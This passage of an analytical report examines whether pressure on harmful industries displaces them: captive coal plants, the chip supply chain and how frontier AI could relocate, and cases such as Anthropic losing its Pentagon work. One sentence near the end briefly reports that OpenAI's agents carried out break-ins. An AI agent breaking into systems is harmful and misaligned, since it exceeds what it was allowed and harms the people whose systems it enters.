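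A captive plant is much less exposed to the withdrawal of Chinese state banks than an ordinary power station. The developer of an ordinary station has to persuade lenders that a public utility will pay for its electricity for decades, while a smelter owner can treat the power plant as part of the factory and pay for it out of nickel sales. A 2022 Indonesian presidential regulation restricts new coal power stations but exempts those that serve certain industries, which leaves much the same gap as China's pledge.

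These plants can appear quickly. A 330-megawatt unit at the Delong nickel complex had not been announced at the time of CREA's 2024 count but was operating by July 2025. Three more captive plants, two in Zimbabwe and one in Indonesia, were added to the planning list that year, with a combined capacity of 2.9 GW. CREA expects private Chinese companies to finance all three.

Captive plants make up a smaller share of current construction than CREA's summary suggests. CREA describes the 12.1 GW under construction in July 2025 as mostly captive, but the plants most clearly tied to industry, the Indonesian nickel plants and Zimbabwe's Prestige plant, total only 4.4 GW. Captive plants are a majority only if the Indian and Laotian projects also count, which brings the total to about 7.2 GW. Much of the rest is ordinary grid power, including 2 GW at Suralaya in Indonesia and 1.3 GW at Payra in Bangladesh.

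The latest figure for Indonesia, reported by the Associated Press, is 17.1 GW of planned Chinese-backed coal capacity, but the 2025 count listed only about 8 GW of named Indonesian projects in planning or under construction. The larger figure may include plants that are already operating.

Captive plants that have started operating since the pledge will emit an estimated 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes, and those in the pipeline would add 1 billion. If all of this were displacement caused by the pledge, it would offset about 41% of the 6.1 billion tonnes that CREA counted as avoided in 2025:

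(1.5 + 1.0) / 6.1 ≈ 0.41

Actual displacement is probably much smaller. A coal plant at an Indonesian smelter doesn't supply the homes in Bangladesh or Kenya that a cancelled plant would have served. Demand for nickel and the ban on ore exports would have drawn smelters to Indonesia even without the pledge. Most captive plants therefore look like growth that the pledge failed to prevent. Displacement in the strict sense would require, for example, that builders offered smelters cheaper power plants because they had lost state contracts, and CREA's counts don't show whether that happened.

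The damage is real whatever caused it, and people living beside a smelter suffer it whether a state or a private company owns the plant. A 2024 study by CREA and an Indonesian research center estimated that air pollution from nickel processing and its captive coal plants in three provinces could cause up to 3,800 deaths a year by 2025 and 5,000 by 2030. A comparison of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour leaves out these deaths.

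China could close much of the gap by applying the pledge to private companies and captive plants, as CREA recommends. This might be harder than restraining state banks, because a bank that stops lending to a foreign utility loses one customer, while a smelter owner that cannot use coal has to find another reliable source of power or build somewhere else. Fuel shortages have also made governments less willing to give up coal. Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines burned more coal after the Iran war disrupted energy supplies in 2026, and Li expects the region's desire for secure energy to test China's commitment to the pledge.

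### Coal at home

The pledge did not apply inside China, where companies kept building coal plants much faster than they ever cancelled them abroad. In the first half of 2026, China brought 30 GW of coal power into operation, 43% more than a year earlier, and retired only 2.7 GW, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026). The 30 GW added is almost as much as the combined capacity of all the Chinese-backed plants abroad that CREA had counted as operating by July 2025. Chinese companies are responsible for 70% of the coal plant capacity in development worldwide, according to Urgewald's *The Global Coal Exit List 2026* (2026).

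China's new coal plants at home are unlikely to be replacements for the overseas projects. Electricity from a plant in China doesn't reach Pakistan or Zimbabwe, and the Chinese government had domestic reasons to want more capacity, including power shortages in 2021 and 2022. The new plants do show how narrow the disapproval was, because China accepted that it should not build coal plants in other countries while it treated coal at home as a matter of energy security.

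Capacity also overstates how much coal China burns. In 2025 its coal capacity grew by 6% while coal generation fell by 1.2%, according to Beyond Coal's *Boom and Bust* (2026), because wind and solar met most or all of the growth in demand. Coal generation then rose by 3.4% in the first half of 2026. Many of the new plants may run for fewer hours than older ones did, but their owners will still have a reason to resist later attempts to close them.

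## Whether frontier AI development can move

China's state banks could stop a coal plant in another country by withholding a loan, because few other lenders would finance it. Frontier AI depends on ASML's machines and TSMC's chip factories even more than those plants depended on Chinese loans. The governments that oversee these two companies could therefore keep AI development out of a country more easily than anyone could keep out cigarettes. Even so, hundreds of thousands of banned chips have reached China, and Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad.

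### What would have to move

To leave a country, a developer would have to take or replace its trained models and code, money, staff, data centers and chips.

A trained model is the part of frontier AI development that can move fastest, because its weights (the numbers that training produces) are a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in a little over two hours. In January 2025 the US government added an export control on the weights of advanced models, but by May it had decided not to enforce the rule that contained it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Nobody can recall weights once they have been released publicly, because others may already have downloaded them.

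Investors can move money across a border in days unless a government blocks the investment, and money is plentiful. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. A developer might find less money in China, where the six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Staff need weeks or months to move, and some would refuse to go. The destination country can deny them visas, but a democratic government has few ways to stop engineers from leaving.

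A developer that moves can't take its data centers with it, so it has to build new ones or rent. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion and used as much power as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese developer DeepSeek is planning an even larger site in Inner Mongolia, first reported in the summer of 2026. It may not begin partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Local authorities can stop such a project by refusing a permit or a grid connection. If large sites are scarce, a developer can split a training run among several smaller ones, as Google and OpenAI reportedly have.

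Chips can travel by air in a day, but the United States requires a license to send advanced ones to China and most of the Middle East. A developer would not need to move its old chips anyway. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold:

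1 − 1 / 2.5 = 0.6

A developer could therefore shift most of its computing within a year or so by sending its new chips to another country, if it had data centers ready there and the suppliers' governments allowed it.

### How a few companies make the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Google's chips are becoming a serious alternative, since their shipments, measured by total computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But if the US government cut a buyer off from Nvidia, the buyer could hardly turn to Google, because the government can restrict sales of Google's chips too.

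Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists a single supplier, ASML of the Netherlands. Each machine costs about $200 million, and the Dutch government controls their export, according to *AI Chip Supply Chain*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI.

TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to make almost every leading AI chip. It also attaches the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three companies sell nearly all of this memory.

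The table's market shares for the second quarter of 2026 come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and its figure for design comes from Stanford HAI.

| Step | Dominant supplier | Share | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of AI computing power | Huawei has a small but growing share |
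| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None of its own, and export controls bar it from buying any |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue | SMIC has 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 50%, with Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% | CXMT is starting to produce it |

The manufacturing figure includes chips for phones and other products, so it understates TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing. SK Hynix's share has fallen from 64% a year earlier, but most of what it lost went to Samsung, another South Korean company.

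Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI (2026) does not expect China to have working EUV machines of its own until after 2030. Until then, TSMC should be able to fit roughly twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area.

New chip suppliers cannot appear quickly. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, reports that chip production has become the main limit on how fast companies can expand AI computing, and that a new factory takes years to build. When chips are this scarce, a developer that stops buying them lets other buyers get them sooner.

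### Where the computing power is

Pilz and colleagues compiled the baseline estimate of each country's share of AI computing power. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources for systems large enough to train advanced models, then added up each system's theoretical maximum performance. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

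Pilz and colleagues think the shares in their dataset are broadly representative, although it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power because companies have little reason to publicize what they own. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar Chinese figures as a minimum, since they include only systems researchers could verify.

The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The American systems were about five times as powerful as the Chinese ones in arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. They were nearly eight times as powerful in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power), with 850,000 to the Chinese systems' 110,000. The second measure takes into account faster, less precise arithmetic, which the Chinese systems probably handled less well.

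A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is based on customs records and domestic production instead of announcements. It puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The earlier 15% estimate for China counted different things, so the drop to 10% does not show that China is falling behind. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise from about 11%, measured by electrical power, to around 15% by 2031.

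The location of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them, because much of their computing power is for rent. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer anywhere might rent from one of them if the law allowed it.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in China, or about as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

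Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also estimated sales on China's gray market from the number of vendors and the size of their deals, which gave about 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of it, so each chip in a confirmed case represents four smuggled chips. If they discover 80%, each represents 1.25, and if they discover 10%, each represents ten.

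Many gray-market orders are for a few hundred chips, far too few to train a frontier model. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. But some alleged schemes were large enough. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China.

Trade records also support this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest the models were trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Such patterns could show that a developer used Blackwell chips but not whether it smuggled them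 or rented them abroad.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting computing time was the easier route, and for years it appeared to be legal. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to third countries on behalf of companies with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly prohibit a data center in Malaysia from buying the chips and selling computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

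The best-documented case of AI work moving under pressure is that of Chinese companies, which were able to keep their offices and staff at home and send only their computing abroad. The pressure came from export law, not stigma, but an American developer facing protests against data centers at home could also move only its computing abroad.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this route. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need a license too. American companies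 that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training used 40% of that, 750 chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ calculations, the ceiling in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute:

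10²⁴ / (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 million seconds

GPT-4 needed more than ten times as many calculations, so training a similar model on 750 chips would take over a year. The limit therefore blocks frontier training but leaves room for smaller projects. A company might try to get around it by renting just under the limit from several providers. The rule counts data centers together if they share work, but inspectors would have to discover the sharing.

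Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His reaction suggests that rented chips mattered a great deal, but it is too early to tell how well the rule works.

The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to move their headquarters, because it applies to any company whose ultimate parent is based in China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, has already moved from China to Singapore. Its move is a poor guide to what a frontier developer could do, because Manus built its product on other companies' models and had no huge training operation to move.

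The Gulf states are another possible destination. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have been investing in AI data centers, but Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that most such national projects were small compared with the leading American systems. They also noted that the United States could withhold chips from any project that threatened its lead. The 2026 conflict with Iran could also slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, according to Epoch AI.

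### The H200 chips that China did not want

The United States has also chosen to allow sales to China of some chips it once withheld. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, now two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. Exports could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

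The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. But by May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s and none had received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to buy Chinese chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

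Several large Chinese internet companies later obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them, CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports. Nvidia gave no reason, but the announcement came a day after the new rule on rented chips and a week after Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the sales, resigned.

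The chips in Hong Kong would provide about two thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026. So for most of the year, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep H200s out of China.

### Chinese chips and cheaper training

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

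Much of that output still depends on foreign parts. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory. Only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on the Chinese-made memory alone, its computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11%.

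Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least in theoretical performance, according to Epoch AI. A data center in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, holds Huawei chips equivalent to an estimated 123,000 H100s and handles some training work, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). That is several times the number of chips that trained GPT-4. Huawei's own center at Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

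Chinese developers still seem to prefer American chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese ones is less reliable. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, but has no current plan to train on them, according to TechNode (2026). The order equals about half the chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so it could take a long time to fill. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China still considers this open to question in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

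Chip controls also weaken as the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. The draft treaty assumes that it falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level, but estimates vary widely. The table shows how much the rate matters for a model that needs 100,000 chips today.

| Computation needed after each year | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|
| A half | 12,500 |
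| A third | About 3,700 |
| A tenth | 100 |

After three years at the slowest of these rates, a developer would still need a large data center, while at the fastest, a few gray-market vendors could supply all the chips. As one sign of progress, Stanford HAI reports that the model OLMo 3.1 Think matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, but this does not necessarily mean that training it took 90 times less computation.

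Leading developers use the same efficiency gains to build stronger models, and the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of four to five each year. A country with few chips may therefore be able to reproduce older frontier models, but it will struggle to build new ones.

### Oil, cigarettes, coal and AI compared

The table sets frontier AI beside the industries in earlier sections.

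| Industry | What is fixed in place | What owners can sell | Suppliers of an essential input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | The oil field | Fields, companies and shares | Many suppliers of rigs and crews |
| Cigarettes | Very little, since many countries can grow tobacco and make cigarettes | Brands, factories and companies | A few makers of filter fiber |
| Coal plants abroad | The plant and the grid or factory it serves | Plants, contracts and loans | Three countries provided over 95% of public foreign finance, but private and local lenders remain |
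| Frontier AI | Data centers, their power supply and chip factories | Chips, computing time, trained models and companies | One maker of EUV machines, one main chip manufacturer and three memory makers |

An oil field stays in the country that regulates it, whoever buys it, but an AI developer could in principle rebuild its whole operation in another country. The seller of a trained model can also keep a copy, so a sale can add a second developer without removing the first.

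Frontier AI has far fewer essential suppliers than the other industries, which makes relocation easier to obstruct. The closest comparison is coal finance before 2021, but after the big public lenders withdrew, private companies could still pay for some coal plants themselves. A frontier developer that can't get chips can't solve the problem with its own money, because building a rival to the chip-equipment maker ASML would take many years.

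### Governments have to use the chokepoint

American policy on chips has changed repeatedly. The government issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 but never enforced it. In November 2025, as part of trade talks with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklist to companies half-owned by blacklisted ones, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Two months later it opened the way for H200 sales, and ten months after that it restricted rented chips.

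Before the latest change, the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules. It described the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this description as a sign of disagreement within the government. Another administration or another round of trade talks could reverse the rule.

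Refusing customers costs American companies little at the moment. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other buyers were waiting for the chips. If supply catches up with demand, companies will have more reason to lobby against the controls. China's government has also threatened unspecified countermeasures.

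The export controls restrict chip sales mainly by the buyer's country rather than by how safely the buyer works, so a careful developer in Beijing faces limits that a careless one in California does not. The present rules would also do little to keep chips from an American developer that moved to a friendly country such as Britain or Japan. To prevent displacement, the United States and its allies would have to refuse to supply any developer they judged too dangerous, wherever it went. Otherwise, if stigma drove a careful American company out of frontier AI, Nvidia could sell the chips that company would have bought to another buyer.

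## Who would take over from an AI lab that stepped back

No leading AI company has yet abandoned frontier development under public pressure, but some have lost or given up particular customers. Those cases show how quickly others take over and whether they are less careful. Google left a military project in 2018, and three large companies stopped offering facial recognition to American police in 2020. In 2026 Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

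### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to analyze drone footage with AI. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, several employees resigned, and about 4,000 signed a letter of protest, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On June 1 executives told staff that Google would not renew its contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company would still work on Maven through March 2019 and did not rule out other military AI contracts.

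The Pentagon therefore had nine months to prepare. Other large technology companies had wanted the work that Google won, according to The Intercept (2019). The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) names the data-analysis company Palantir as the successor, while Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon. "Took over" is a little misleading. Microsoft had joined Maven early on, and Palantir started building software for it in 2018, while Google was still there, according to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project.

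Google's algorithms stayed in use after the company left Project Maven. The Maven team had another firm maintain them until Apple bought that firm in early 2020 and stopped the work. A developer that leaves after delivering a working system may be unable to take it back.

Maven later spread through every branch of the US military. In 2022 an Army corps used it to send Ukraine as many as 267 potential targets in a day. Much of this growth would probably have happened even if Google had stayed, so it doesn't count as displacement, but it suggests that others eventually replaced nearly everything Google withdrew.

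Google's exit may still have caused a delay. One member of the Maven team blamed the company's resistance for holding up the technology, and claimed that without the delay, ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul would have lived. He was defending his own project, and better software might not have prevented the strike. The harm from delay is also hard to count, because delay leads to deaths if Maven helps soldiers notice civilians, but may save lives if Maven mainly lets them attack more targets.

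It is unknown whether Google's successors were less careful. The project has a classified budget and has been exempt for years from journalists' freedom of information requests. Google responded to the protest by promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Maven revived Palantir's military business, which had seemed to be winding down, so the project strengthened a company with few doubts about such work.

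### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would leave the facial recognition market. Amazon barred police from using its system for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until the country had a national law on it. The digital-rights group EFF took IBM's announcement as proof that activism was working.

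Very little business changed hands. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* points out that Microsoft had not been selling the technology to police departments. An analyst quoted in CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020) called the three companies "not very significant players". More than 80 companies offered facial recognition or verification worldwide, and five of them, including Clearview AI and Japan's NEC, confirmed they would keep working with police. Little-known companies held most of the American contracts, according to a researcher quoted in Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

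Clearview, which lets police search billions of photographs copied from the web, has since grown a great deal. It claimed about 1 million police searches by March 2023 and 2 million roughly a year later. Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* does not make clear whether these are annual figures or running totals. If they are running totals, searches per year may not have grown.

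The 2020 announcements by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft probably explain little of Clearview's growth. More than 600 law enforcement agencies already had access to its database by then, and the three companies had few police customers for it to win. Agency staff were also adopting it on their own. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) reports that staff at 1,803 agencies had run searches, often without their leaders' knowledge.

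The relative harm depended on which supplier a police department chose. Regulators in Europe and Australia have repeatedly fined Clearview for breaches of privacy, according to the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*. NEC did very well in US government tests, and one of its algorithms showed no detectable demographic bias. In an earlier study, systems from Microsoft and IBM were least accurate for darker-skinned women, although that study tested whether they could identify gender, not match a face to a name. A police department that chose NEC might therefore have made fewer mistakes than one that bought from IBM. It would still have made some, since an NEC algorithm was one of two in a system that allegedly led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit.

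A law would have applied to all of these suppliers. Boston banned the city's use of facial recognition that summer, and Democrats in Congress proposed barring federal agencies from using it. But in September 2025 the US immigration agency ICE signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The US military was already using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in classified systems when contract talks broke down in February 2026. Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes". On February 27 the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products.

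Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours. Elon Musk's xAI and Google also accepted the Pentagon's wording. The Pentagon has since listed eight companies that will provide AI on its classified networks. Not all of them are substitutes for Claude, since Oracle and Amazon Web Services mainly rent out computing power.

Switching models took much longer than signing contracts. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved and that he expected to finish that month, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic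 by October*.

Replacing Claude in the military's systems took more than six months, even though the customer had ordered the change and several suppliers were eager to help. Scientific American explains that engineers have to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement must pass strict security reviews. But the military could keep using Claude until a substitute was ready, so its total use of AI did not need to fall. A handover like this can produce a replacement rate close to 1 even when it is slow.

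Michael claimed that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he was hardly neutral. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official was comparing a full commercial service with a government platform that lacked features such as AI agents, so this isn't a fair test of the models either.

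Google chose to leave in 2018, whereas Anthropic's customer expelled it for insisting on safeguards, so disapproval fell on the company asking for stricter limits. In August a California judge ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic had challenged that ruling but had not overturned it by mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

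The Washington ruling could discourage other companies from building safeguards into their models. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery. Any developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks could face the same argument, so a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

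### Were the new suppliers less careful?

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it was more careful than Anthropic. It lists Anthropic's two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety systems and has its own cleared staff involved. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow.

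The published wording is weaker than that list suggests. It lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and it bars the AI from independently directing weapons only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies even if they change later. The company has published only part of the contract, so outsiders cannot check whether other clauses weaken these protections.

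Google's terms appear to be looser. According to a report that Reuters could not verify, Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and has no right to veto lawful operations. The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) think this does not bind the Pentagon. One researcher called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

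The same company can accept one military project and reject another. Google signed the classified deal, but Tom's Hardware reports that after an internal ethics review it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

Changing suppliers probably made little difference to the harm from most military work. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president and was using Anthropic's tools in its operations in Iran. Anthropic's two limits were much narrower than a refusal to take part in war. Relative harm exceeds 1 only if the Pentagon uses the new models for something Anthropic would have prevented.

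Even a few uses that Anthropic would have refused could substantially increase total harm. Suppose Claude did 100 tasks that each caused one unit of harm, and its replacement did the same tasks plus a surveillance program that Anthropic would have refused. If that program caused 20 units of harm, total harm would rise by a fifth, even though 100 of the 101 tasks were the same.

Anthropic might not have been able to prevent that extra task anyway. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that a person involved in the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies doubted Anthropic could see enough of the military's operations to check every use of its model. If so, the companies may differ less in practice than in their contracts.

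Anthropic's refusal also seems to have improved the first rival contract. OpenAI's deal drew so much criticism that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". By March 2, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. A company that refuses publicly can therefore influence whoever replaces it. But Google signed its looser agreement less than two months later and faced less criticism, so the effect did not last long.

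A company's military contracts are also a poor guide to how safely it develops its models. OpenAI promised the Pentagon strong safeguards in February, five months before its agents carried out the break-ins.

The table gives rough values for the formula.

| Withdrawal | Replacement rate | Speed | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google from Maven | Close to 1 in the long run | Nine months' notice, then possibly some delay | Unknown |
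| Amazon, IBM and Microsoft from police facial recognition | Close to 1, but they had little business to withdraw | Immediate, since other suppliers already served the police | Possibly below 1 with NEC, probably above 1 with Clearview |
| Anthropic from the Pentagon | Close to 1 | Hours to sign a rival, more than six months to move 90% of the work | About 1 for most tasks, higher for uses Anthropic would have blocked |

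These high replacement rates come from markets where customers were determined to buy and several suppliers had a product ready. If an AI company shut down, the rates would probably be a good guide to what would happen to its customers, but a much weaker guide to what would happen to its research.

### How much time a lead buys

The length of a delay depends on how far behind the next developer is. Scher and colleagues put a Chinese company about six months behind the United States, and Bostrom thought the leading developers were only a few months ahead of their rivals.

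Suppose the leading lab is three months from building a dangerous new system and its closest rival is six months behind. The rival would build it in nine months, so if the leader stops today, the system arrives six months later than it otherwise would. That assumes the rival keeps its present pace. If it hires the leader's staff, takes over the leader's customers and works 20% faster, it needs only 7.5 months, and the delay shrinks to 4.5. But a rival that had been learning from the leader's models might slow down. At 80% of its former pace, it would need about 11 months, and the delay would grow to about eight.

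A lab with a lead of several months can easily pause briefly, as Anthropic did for 14 days, and stay ahead. If it leaves permanently, a rival eventually catches up, and the lab's safety work then helps only if the rival adopts it.

A rival can also catch up in capability before it catches up in use. OpenAI already had a model that the Pentagon wanted when Anthropic lost its contract, yet moving the work took more than six months. If the harm comes from widespread use, as with surveillance, replacement could therefore take longer than the technical gap suggests. The technical gap matters more for an accident inside a laboratory, which can happen before the company has sold the model to anyone.

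### Staff who protest and staff who leave

Google's workers had much more influence in 2018 than in 2026. Their protest against Maven ended the company's contract, but the letter against the new classified deal did not stop it, even after growing from nearly 600 signatures to about 1,000. Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their position and that Google had closed many of the mailing lists they once used to organize. One researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal.

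Google could also argue in 2026 that rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that refusing could bring serious legal and business risks. The treatment of Anthropic made those risks credible. Each company that signs makes it easier for the next to say that refusing would achieve nothing, so the replacement argument can become truer as more companies act on it.

Axios reports that AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon in February 2026 may have feared their engineers would revolt, as engineers had in 2018. OpenAI faced internal dissent after its deal, and at least one senior employee resigned.

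Where an engineer goes after leaving OpenAI affects who builds AI. One who joins a more careful developer takes useful skills there, while one who leaves the field removes some talent from the industry but also a critic from OpenAI. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 engineers would protest against a dangerous project. If 15 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, only 15 potential protesters remain, and the company may find it easier to go ahead with the next project.

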